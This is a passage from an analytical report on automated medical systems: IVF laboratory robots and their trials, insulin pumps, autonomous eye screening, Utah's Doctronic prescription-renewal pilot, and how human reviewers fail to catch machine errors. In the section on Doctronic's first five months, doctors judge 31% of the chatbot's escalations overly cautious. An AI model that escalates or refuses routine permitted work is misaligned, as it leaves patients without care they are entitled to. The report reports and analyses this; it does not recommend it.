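The headline wrongly calls this birth "fully automated" and also wrongly calls it the "first", since Overture's babies were born two years earlier. Injecting each egg took 23 steps, or 115 for five eggs. Contemporary OB/GYN gives a "digital intervention rate of 49.6%", which seems to mean that a person intervened in 57 of the 115 steps and the machine did the other 58 alone. Zurowska instead takes the figure to mean that the AI performed nearly half the steps alone and the operator controlled the rest.

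These readings differ by only one step, so either way the machine did about half. The Express Tribune's *World's first baby born via AI-powered IVF system* is harder to reconcile with them, because it describes an operator who started every step by pressing a button. If that is right, every step needed a human command, and the 49.6% measures something narrower, perhaps how often the software could finish a step once the operator had started it.

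The distinction matters because it determines whether the operator was "in the loop", starting every step, or only "on the loop", supervising while the machine ran. Either way, someone was watching throughout.

### The Pearl pilot

Conceivable then linked three systems that together perform the laboratory's work on the day of egg collection. Chavez-Badiola and colleagues published a pilot study of them in February 2026. Pearl 1 prepares the sperm. Pearl 2 finds the eggs in the fluid the doctor has drawn from the ovaries and removes the surrounding cells. Pearl 3 selects a sperm, immobilises it with a laser and injects it into the egg.

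Eleven patients took part in Guadalajara between April and October 2024, eight of them using donor eggs. The researchers divided each patient's eggs between the machines and embryologists working by hand. This is a good design because both groups of eggs come from the same woman after the same drugs. The split was random, according to BiotechHunter's *Automation of Gamete Preparation, Intracytoplasmic Sperm Injection (ICSI), Embryo Culture, and Vitrification*, a copy of the study's registry entry. Before the split, an embryologist blurred the view so that nobody could steer the better-looking eggs into one group.

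Dirican gives the results, from which the last row follows.

| | Machines | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 70 | 58 |
| Fertilised | 45 (64.3%) | 47 (81.0%) |
| Usable blastocysts, as a share of fertilised eggs | 19 (42.2%) | 28 (59.6%) |
| Usable blastocysts, as a share of all eggs | 27.1% | 48.3% |

The machines did worse at both stages, and the losses multiply. At these rates, a woman with 12 eggs would get about three usable blastocysts from the machines and about six from the embryologists. If each egg counts as an independent case, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the last row runs from about 5 to 38 percentage points. Eggs from the same patient are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

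Because the machines worked in sequence, the comparison can't show which one caused the difference. A poorly prepared sperm sample, an egg damaged during stripping or a poorly performed injection could each lower fertilisation. The gap after fertilisation is more puzzling, since both groups of embryos grew under the same conditions. Something that happened to the eggs on the first day may have affected the embryos later.

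The clinic transferred 12 embryos from the automated group, one at a time, and five led to live births. That 41.7% rate is encouraging for the patients but is weak evidence of how well the machines work. With 12 transfers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. Most of the patients had donor eggs, which usually come from young women and tend to have good results. A rate per transfer also leaves out the eggs that never became embryos, and the machines did worse at that stage.

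Chavez-Badiola and colleagues present the study as a test of feasibility, and it was far too small to show that the methods were equivalent. If fertilisation by hand succeeds 80% of the time and the machine is exactly as good, a trial would need about 1,000 eggs in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points.

Conceivable also sponsored the pilot, and its people were among the authors. The pilot ran at a single clinic with ties to the company, with operators who knew the system well. It excluded men with severe fertility problems and couples whose eggs had failed to fertilise before. The senior embryologist could also exclude anyone with other abnormalities that might reduce success, according to the registry copy at Syfrah. The pilot therefore included few of the patients who most need a skilled embryologist, yet the embryologists still did better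 than the machines. Any bias from the company's involvement would presumably have favoured its machines.

### Counting autonomy

AURA, Conceivable's newer system, is meant to do all the laboratory's work, from preparing sperm to freezing embryos. Dwoskin and Murphy say it automates 205 manual steps and uses a small robot to carry dishes between stations. It is more than five metres long and weighs over two tonnes, according to 24 Chasa's *Родиха се 19 бебета от ембриони, създадени от ИИ робот*.

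Conceivable began a trial of AURA in Mexico City in December 2024 and planned to enrol 150 patients. A laboratory manager supervises the automated work and can override any step, so a human is on the loop. The two main outcomes are the time each task takes and "autonomy". MedPath's *Automation of the In Vitro Fertilization Laboratory*, which copies the registry entry, defines autonomy as the proportion of tasks that AURA completes successfully without human intervention.

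Measuring autonomy is sensible in an engineering trial, and more honest than calling a system "fully automated". But a system with a high autonomy percentage can still need a lot of human help. If AURA completed each step unaided 99% of the time, and failures were independent, it would complete all 205 steps unaided in only about 13% of cycles (0.99 to the power of 205) and would need about two interventions per cycle on average. The percentage also depends on how the company divides the work into tasks, because splitting an easy task into five would raise it without changing the machine.

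The figure counts moving a dish and piercing an egg equally, although a system that reliably moves dishes but often needs help with injection has automated the less important part. It also doesn't show how much was at stake each time a person intervened. An embryologist might nudge a badly placed dish, with no harm to the patient, or take over because the needle is about to rupture an egg, when a moment's delay could mean she loses one of only a handful.

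It also matters whether the machine or the manager noticed the problem. The machine may detect that it has lost track of a sperm, stop and alert the manager, which is escalation. Or it may carry on until the manager notices and steps in to prevent damage. Each case counts as one intervention, but a manager could perhaps supervise several machines at once only if they reliably escalate. A manager who had stopped injecting eggs by hand might also have lost some of the skill needed to take over.

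A careless manager could make the system look more autonomous by missing errors that a careful one would have corrected. The requirement that a task be completed "successfully" prevents this only if someone notices the failure. The trial records some failures separately, including eggs that die within 24 hours of injection. To interpret the autonomy score, a reader would want a log of each intervention that gives the step, who or what detected the problem, how much time was left, and what happened to the egg.

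The trial assigns a random quarter of eggs to ordinary care and the rest to AURA. That could provide the same kind of comparison as the Pearl pilot, but the main plan in the trial's entry (Syfrah, 2024) is to test AURA against benchmarks set in advance. The trial excludes several groups with poor prospects, including men with very low sperm counts and women who have had repeated miscarriages. If the benchmarks come from ordinary patients, AURA could meet them partly because its cases are easier. The listed outcomes extend to a fetal heartbeat but not to live birth.

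### Tasks that machines do better

Some laboratory work looks more promising to automate than injection. *Automation in the gamete laboratory* (Paulson, 2026) describes a device that separates out eggs by passing fluid from the ovaries through tiny channels. Mutlu and colleagues used it on samples from 582 patients after experienced embryologists had searched them. The device found at least one more egg in 54.3% of the samples. It found 583 eggs in all, of which 41.2% were mature. That is about 240 mature eggs, or two for every five patients.

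Paulson, a fertility doctor, is enthusiastic about automation but says that machines have not yet surpassed the dexterity of embryologists who do these tasks all day. The egg-finding device doesn't need that dexterity. It searches fluid that the embryologists have finished with, so the patient is hardly worse off if it finds nothing. It also doesn't copy what an embryologist does with a pipette. *Monash-led study examines AI-driven IVF* reports a similar argument from engineers at Monash University, who want to redesign laboratory steps as well as automate the existing ones.

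The automation of freezing is more advanced. Dirican describes a randomised trial of Gavi, a semi-automated freezing system, in which 94% of newly fertilised eggs survived, compared with 96.7% of those frozen by hand. Dirican regards the two methods as clinically equivalent, but Gavi took 81 minutes and the manual method took 47. Overture sells a palm-sized device, DaVitri, that prepares eggs for freezing in a doctor's office at the press of a button. Dwoskin and Murphy cite company studies in which 98.3% of eggs prepared with DaVitri survived thawing, compared with 96.4% for standard methods. Regulators in Panama, Brazil, Argentina and Chile have approved the device.

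### From pilot to clinic

Commercial plans are well ahead of the published trials. In July 2026 IVI RMA (2026), a large international chain of fertility clinics, announced that it would install AURA in a US clinic in 2027. Conceivable had earlier planned to enter the US market in 2026. Femtech Insider's *IVI RMA Global Partners with Conceivable Life Sciences* (2026) reports that the chain is also investing in Conceivable and that its executive chairman, Antonio Pellicer, is joining the company's board. IVI RMA is therefore not an independent judge of the system.

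By then the pilot studies had treated more than 100 patients and processed more than 1,000 eggs. That many eggs would allow a fairly informative comparison if Conceivable publishes the results for the quarter that went to ordinary care. The company says AURA works "under the supervision of embryologists", but hasn't said how many systems one embryologist would supervise.

AURA's regulatory status in the United States is unclear. Dwoskin and Murphy reported in late 2025 that US regulators had approved none of Conceivable's or Overture's devices. In July, Conceivable Life Sciences (2026) announced new executives for the US launch but did not mention FDA clearance. An agreement with a clinic does not give a company permission to sell a device, so the 2027 launch date is best read as a plan.

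Overture has moved faster outside the United States. MedTech Spectrum's *Overture Life Introduces Robotic ICSI to Transform IVF Procedures* announces the first clinical use of the company's injection workstation at centres in Peru, Turkey, Bolivia, South Korea and Argentina. Chang says robotic ICSI is more than ten years from deployment, but also notes Overture's agreement with an Istanbul hospital, with a target of over 6,000 cycles a year. Clinics are already using the robots, so the forecast is wrong about when use will start, though ten years may still be a reasonable guess at when there will be good evidence for them.

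### Must the doctor's work be automated too?

Dirican argues that automating the laboratory alone will not do much for patients. Doctors still stimulate the ovaries, collect the eggs and transfer the embryo, and their results vary just as embryologists' do. Even a perfect laboratory can't make up for a badly stimulated cycle. Dirican concludes that "either both halves of the cycle automate together, or neither does", and cites the two main results so far as support. iDAScore failed to show non-inferiority and the Pearl machines performed poorly, both in studies where doctors worked in the conventional way.

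Neither result supports the argument. In the Pearl pilot, the eggs in both groups came from the same women, so the doctor's work was the same for the machines and the embryologists and can't explain why the machines' eggs did worse. The Illingworth trial assigned patients at random, which should have spread any differences in doctors' skill evenly between the groups.

Poor work by the doctor reduces the benefit of a better laboratory but does not remove it, so the reasoning is also wrong to treat IVF as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose a birth requires both halves of the cycle to go well, with a 60% chance for the doctor's half and a 50% chance for the laboratory's. The overall chance is 30%. Improving the laboratory's half to 60% raises the overall chance to 36%. If the doctor's half had only a 40% chance, the same improvement would still raise the overall chance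 from 20% to 24%.

Dirican's own review includes a likely example of laboratory results improving without automating the doctor's work. In a study of 3,439 frozen embryo transfers, laboratories that used a simpler warming method had an ongoing pregnancy rate of 60.4%, compared with 55.4% for the standard method. The study was not randomised, so the method may not account for all of the difference.

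The weakest-link argument works better for the number of patients a clinic can treat. If its doctors can collect eggs from 500 women a year, a laboratory with room for 1,000 will use only half its capacity. The bottleneck can be the doctors or the laboratory, depending on the place. Dwoskin and Murphy cite Wyoming, where patients can see a fertility doctor but the nearest laboratory is in Colorado. Automating the laboratory could help there even if doctors kept working as they do now.

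Dirican is more persuasive about what companies have chosen to automate inside the laboratory. They have built machines for injection, freezing and embryo selection, although embryologists already do the first two to a fairly uniform standard and selection mostly changes the order in which embryos are transferred. Almost nobody is automating the biopsy for genetic testing, or the delicate job of moving the sampled cells into a tube. A clumsy biopsy can damage the embryo. If the cells are lost during the move, the test gives no result, and the clinic may discard a healthy embryo.

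## Where does software already act on patients without approval of each decision?

Somebody still watches nearly every automated step in the IVF laboratory, but elsewhere in medicine software already acts without a person approving each decision. Insulin pumps adjust their users' doses every few minutes, and camera systems in primary care clinics assess whether people with diabetes need to see an eye specialist. Utah has agreed to let a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, eventually without a doctor reviewing them first, though so far a doctor still approves each renewal.

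| | Insulin pump | Eye screening | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Raise, lower or stop the flow of insulin and give small extra doses | Tell the patient to see a specialist or come back in a year | Recommend renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, and issue them in later phases |
| What limits it | Dose caps and the user's personal settings | One question, in adults with diabetes and no known diabetic eye disease | A list of about 190 drugs, with no new prescriptions or dose changes |
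| When it hands over | It loses the sensor signal | The photographs are too poor to read | The case is complex, the information conflicts, or a patient or pharmacist asks |
| What happens if it fails | Glucose goes too high or too low, often within hours | Eye disease may go untreated for a year or more | The patient keeps taking a drug that has become unsafe |
| Who watches | The user, with a clinician checking the records at visits | Usually nobody rereads each image | A doctor, before each renewal for now, and afterwards in later phases |

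### Insulin every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little can lead to a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood (ketoacidosis), and too much can cause seizures or unconsciousness. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump. The sensor typically sends a reading every five minutes, and software predicts glucose levels and adjusts the pump's insulin delivery.

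Control-IQ, a system from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose levels 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it reduces the background flow of insulin if the predicted level is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and stops the flow if it is below 70, the usual threshold for low glucose. It increases the flow if the predicted level is above 160. Above 180, it can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour.

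Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the software predicts a level of 210. Bringing that down to 110, the target for extra doses, would take two units. Control-IQ gives only 60% of the calculated dose, or 1.2 units. If the sensor is reading much too high and glucose is really heading for 130, those 1.2 units would bring the user down to 70. The full two units would bring them down to 30, which is an emergency. When the sensor is right, this caution costs little, because the software can give more an hour later. (The real calculation also allows for insulin still working from earlier doses.)

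No doctor could approve 288 adjustments a day. The doctor and patient choose the settings in advance, and the patient is a "human on the loop" who monitors the system and can step in, but who is asleep for about a third of the day. Most patients also still enter meals into the pump before eating, because insulin delivered under the skin works too slowly to catch up with a meal. If the sensor signal is lost for about 20 minutes, Control-IQ returns to the patient's preset insulin rate.

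The evidence for these systems is much stronger than for anything in the IVF laboratory. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) gave 112 people Control-IQ and 56 people a sensor and pump without automatic control. The share of time with glucose in the healthy range (70 to 180 mg/dL) rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, or about two and a half more hours a day, and stayed at 59% without it. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person using Control-IQ had ketoacidosis.

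A more recent trial found a similar benefit in type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) followed 319 insulin users for 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automated delivery and from 51% to 52% without it.

Automation seems to suit this task because glucose readings soon reflect the effect of each dose. If the software gives slightly too much insulin, the next few readings fall and it gives less. It can't remove insulin already delivered, so the dose caps matter, and it can't correct for a fault it doesn't detect, such as a kinked tube. Some failures start outside the dosing software. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its phone app that could crash repeatedly and drain the pump's battery. The FDA listed 224 reported injuries.

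### Instructions within a doctor's limits

UpDoc, software that the FDA cleared in 2025, tells patients how much insulin to take. A clinician sets the target and the limits, and the software adjusts the dose within them without the clinician approving each one. For example, a clinician might allow the dose to rise by two units every three days until morning glucose falls below 130, with a ceiling of 40 units.

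By the definitions used here, UpDoc is autonomous from the clinician's point of view, although the patient still has to inject the insulin and can refuse. It gets feedback over days, which leaves more time to notice a mistake, but it relies on the patient to take readings and follow instructions correctly.

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), including a founder of UpDoc, tested this approach in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*. They gave 16 adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin, and 16 others ordinary care. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days without it, probably in large part because patients in ordinary care rarely hear from their doctor. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms.

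### One question about the eye

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects light. Patients often notice nothing until they have lost some sight, and treatment works best before then. Doctors therefore recommend regular checks, but many patients never get them.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports whether it has found more than mild disease. If it has, the patient should see a specialist, and if it hasn't, the patient should return in a year. The software gives no diagnosis if the photographs are too poor to analyse.

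Detecting diabetic retinopathy suits automation partly because specialists can check whether a diagnosis is right. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics and compared the software's results with expert readings of more detailed images. The software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

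If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a test that accurate would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people without the disease, so roughly half of the referrals would be unnecessary. A patient referred unnecessarily has to attend another appointment, where the specialist corrects the mistake. A missed case is worse because nothing prompts anyone to look again until the next screening. The test also checks only for diabetic eye disease, so a patient who mistakes it for a full eye examination could miss treatment for glaucoma.

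Other products may miss far more cases. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, Aaron Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening algorithms on images from more than 23,000 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The researchers did not say which product produced which result, so a clinic can't use the study to choose one, but the wide range is a good reason to test a product on local patients before letting it work alone.

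The best argument for these systems is that they reach people who would otherwise go unscreened. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, compared with 22% of those referred. Some of that gain comes from having a camera in the clinic, and might also be achieved if a person read the photographs remotely. Adoption has been slow. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye screening in the United States, where more than 30 million people have diabetes.

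### A chatbot that renews prescriptions

Software that renews prescriptions has to make a broader judgment, though the task looks just as routine. It has to decide whether a drug that suited a patient some months ago still does.

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Doctronic's patients pay $4 for a renewal. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, and the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in health. The software then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

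State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a trial period, and it did so for Doctronic in a contract the parties signed in October 2025. The pilot launched publicly in January 2026. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It also lists at least ten contraceptives and progesterone, whose uses include treating infertility. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids.

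The contract sets out three phases. A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software issues renewals and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. Only the first phase keeps a human in the loop. The second resembles the audit clinic described earlier, because a patient may take the pills before a doctor finds a mistake.

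Accounts of these phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the software handles that class alone. The contract sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. Its drug list covers at least nine classes, so a per-class rule would require at least 2,250 reviews. Under the contract's wording, contraceptives could move to the second phase even if nearly all the reviewed renewals had been for blood pressure pills. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10% of cases are checked in the second phase, while the contract requires a review of every case.

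As of October 2026, no class of drug in Utah's Doctronic program could be renewed without a doctor's review. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that month that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation. Doctronic has therefore served as decision support in practice, although the state's launch announcement, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called it the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills".

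### What the first five months showed

Utah published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

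When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that one or the other found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. At these rates, the software would recommend about 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first doctor would approve 655 and want more information on 65. The second would approve about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither approved.

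The 97% agreement rate is biased in the software's favor because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had also checked the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, there would have been about 59 more disputed cases. The first doctor's 91% is the better figure to use. The second doctor disagreed with most of the requests for more information, which suggests that some of them were unnecessary, or at least that doctors differ on how much checking a renewal needs.

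Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, the company has an interest in the result, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. Agreement is also a weak measure of safety, because the doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate using the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the software and the doctor could agree and both be wrong.

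As evidence, Doctronic had offered the state an earlier study in which its AI and human clinicians agreed on treatment in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Two of the study's authors are the company's founders. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study doesn't show whether the software can tell when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

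Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations were too cautious. If it turned all of those overcautious escalations into approvals, the software would recommend renewal in about 81% of cases. But doctors would then no longer review the cases the software had been least sure about. The state's office, by contrast, has called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

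### What a pharmacy record leaves out

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the pilot's main weakness is that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or notes from a hospital visit. A prescription may therefore still look active after a hospital doctor has stopped the drug.

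High blood pressure makes contraceptive pills containing oestrogen riskier, but a woman renewing her pill may not know that her blood pressure has risen. Even if she answers every question honestly, the software will have no reason to escalate her case. A doctor reviewing the same answers would have no reason for concern either, unless they required a recent measurement.

The office argues in its defence that ordinary renewals are often no better. In many practices a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little review of each one, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Some of these people will stop taking their medicine if renewing it is too much trouble, and the memo cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to 125,000 US deaths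 a year.

The argument is reasonable, but the 125,000 figure does little to support it. People skip medicines because of cost, side effects and forgetfulness, and faster renewals don't fix any of these. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, estimates that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30%, and that share includes patients who can't afford the drug. The office also concedes that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least see the patient, and that missing records matter most in chronic illness, which is the area Doctronic works in.

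The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record, or a video visit with a doctor, before any renewal. It instead recommended a softer rule, that Doctronic offer both and record the reason if a patient declined. Its reason was that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo proposes requiring recent blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, and for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, so the list was less safe than the office's reasoning assumed.

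The memo's other proposals were more convincing. They would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and refer to a doctor any patient on a blood thinner who reports bleeding. They would also make Doctronic delete a term of service that says the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", even though it has malpractice insurance for the AI.

### The medical board's objection

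Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. At a meeting in March, its chair, Alan Smith, said he feared that nothing would change "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement and that, without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

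The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

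The reply gives a fair reason not to stop the first phase at once, but it doesn't answer the board's main worry, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can stop requiring that review. A doctor's approval also doesn't guarantee safety when the doctor sees only what the software collected. However, the board compares the software with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get from their own doctors. Comparing missed doses and hospital visits among Doctronic's patients with those among similar patients who renew in the usual way would be more useful than exchanging more letters.

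Other groups took the board's side. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organisation, wrote in May that the state cannot treat renewal as a low-risk administrative exercise. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

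The objections have had some effect. The state has set up a joint working group with the board. It kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The contract's original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the contract allows one extension of up to a year.

Utah announced three more pilots that month. Nolla Health's app can write a patient's first prescription for certain acne creams and gels. This is a bigger step than renewing a prescription, but the drugs are much safer. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Expect Fitness uses AI to plan exercises for pelvic floor problems, including those that follow childbirth. Physical therapists will review the plans at first, according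 to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

The third company, August AI, renews prescriptions much as Doctronic does. In its final phase, doctors must check at least 5% of prescriptions in each class of medication, according to Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*, so even rarely used classes get some review. Nolla also met the medical board before it received approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews.

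## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The doctors who check Doctronic's renewals and the embryologists who approve a program's ranking are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. They sometimes do, but they can also reject a correct output. If the software is accurate, reviewers have far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. The errors left at the end are the machine's mistakes that the reviewer missed, plus the correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled:

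final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If a machine is wrong in 3% of 10,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors fixes 120 of the 300 and leaves 180. If the same reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,700 correct outputs, that adds 194 errors. The total is then 374, or 3.74%, so the patients would have been better off with the machine alone.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer fixes more cases than they spoil, which means more than half of their overrides have to be right. In this example, only 120 of 314 are. For review to reduce errors here, *f* would have to be below about 1.24% (0.03 × 0.4 ÷ 0.97), and that limit falls as the machine improves.

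| Machine's error rate | Highest *f* at which review helps, if the reviewer catches 40% of errors | If the reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 3% | 1.24% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.81% |

The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong and that a reviewer who spots an error replaces it with the right answer. It also gives all errors equal weight, which is often unreasonable. In eye screening, for instance, a missed case is worse than a needless referral. If each error the reviewer fixes is ten times as harmful as each one they add, review is worthwhile in the example for any *f* up to about 12.4%.

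The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although they depend on the cases and on how the clinic organises the work. *d* can be much lower than the reviewer's general accuracy. A radiologist who reads 90% of ordinary scans correctly may catch far fewer than 90% of a program's errors, because the program tends to fail on difficult scans.

The embryo-ranking test by Kim and colleagues gives an idea of how large *f* can get. The program alone reached 66%, but the embryologists who saw its scores reached only 50%. They must have rejected at least about 24% of its correct choices, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

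### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the usual explanation for a low *d*. It can lead people to miss a problem the system didn't flag (an error of omission) or to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission). *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

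Deferring to a program is not always bias. A reviewer who knows that the program is right 97% of the time, and that they are right 90% of the time, has a good reason to accept an answer they would not have given. Deference becomes bias when the reviewer had evidence against the answer, such as a visible lump on a scan, and didn't look at it or gave it too little weight. Experiments mostly count wrong answers, and the reasons for those answers are harder to observe, so it is hard to tell the two apart.

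Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. At an error rate of 3%, a reviewer sees about 32 correct outputs for every wrong one. Skipping the check on any of those 32 does no harm, and each harmless skip makes the next check seem a little less necessary.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. A clinic creates the same obstacle to correction if an embryologist can approve a recommendation with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it.

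The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, as we might expect when they have less attention to spare. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied on it more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less.

Seeing the machine's answer early can cause anchoring, in which the first information a person receives influences their judgement too much. A pathologist who has just read "40% tumour cells" may adjust from that figure when they should estimate the percentage from the slide alone.

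Reviewers may have as much trouble catching a person's mistakes as a machine's. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

### Giving clinicians wrong advice on purpose

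In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggestions attributed to a fictitious AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

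*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

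Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when doctors received sound recommendations and 76.1% when some were flawed.

Those scores are averages over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, they differed by about 28 points on the three with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but not whether training helped, because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison.

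Rosbach and colleagues used a working program that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Some genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, so if a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and get a false negative, which could lead to the wrong treatment. The experts worked alone, and two weeks later repeated the task with the program's estimates. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

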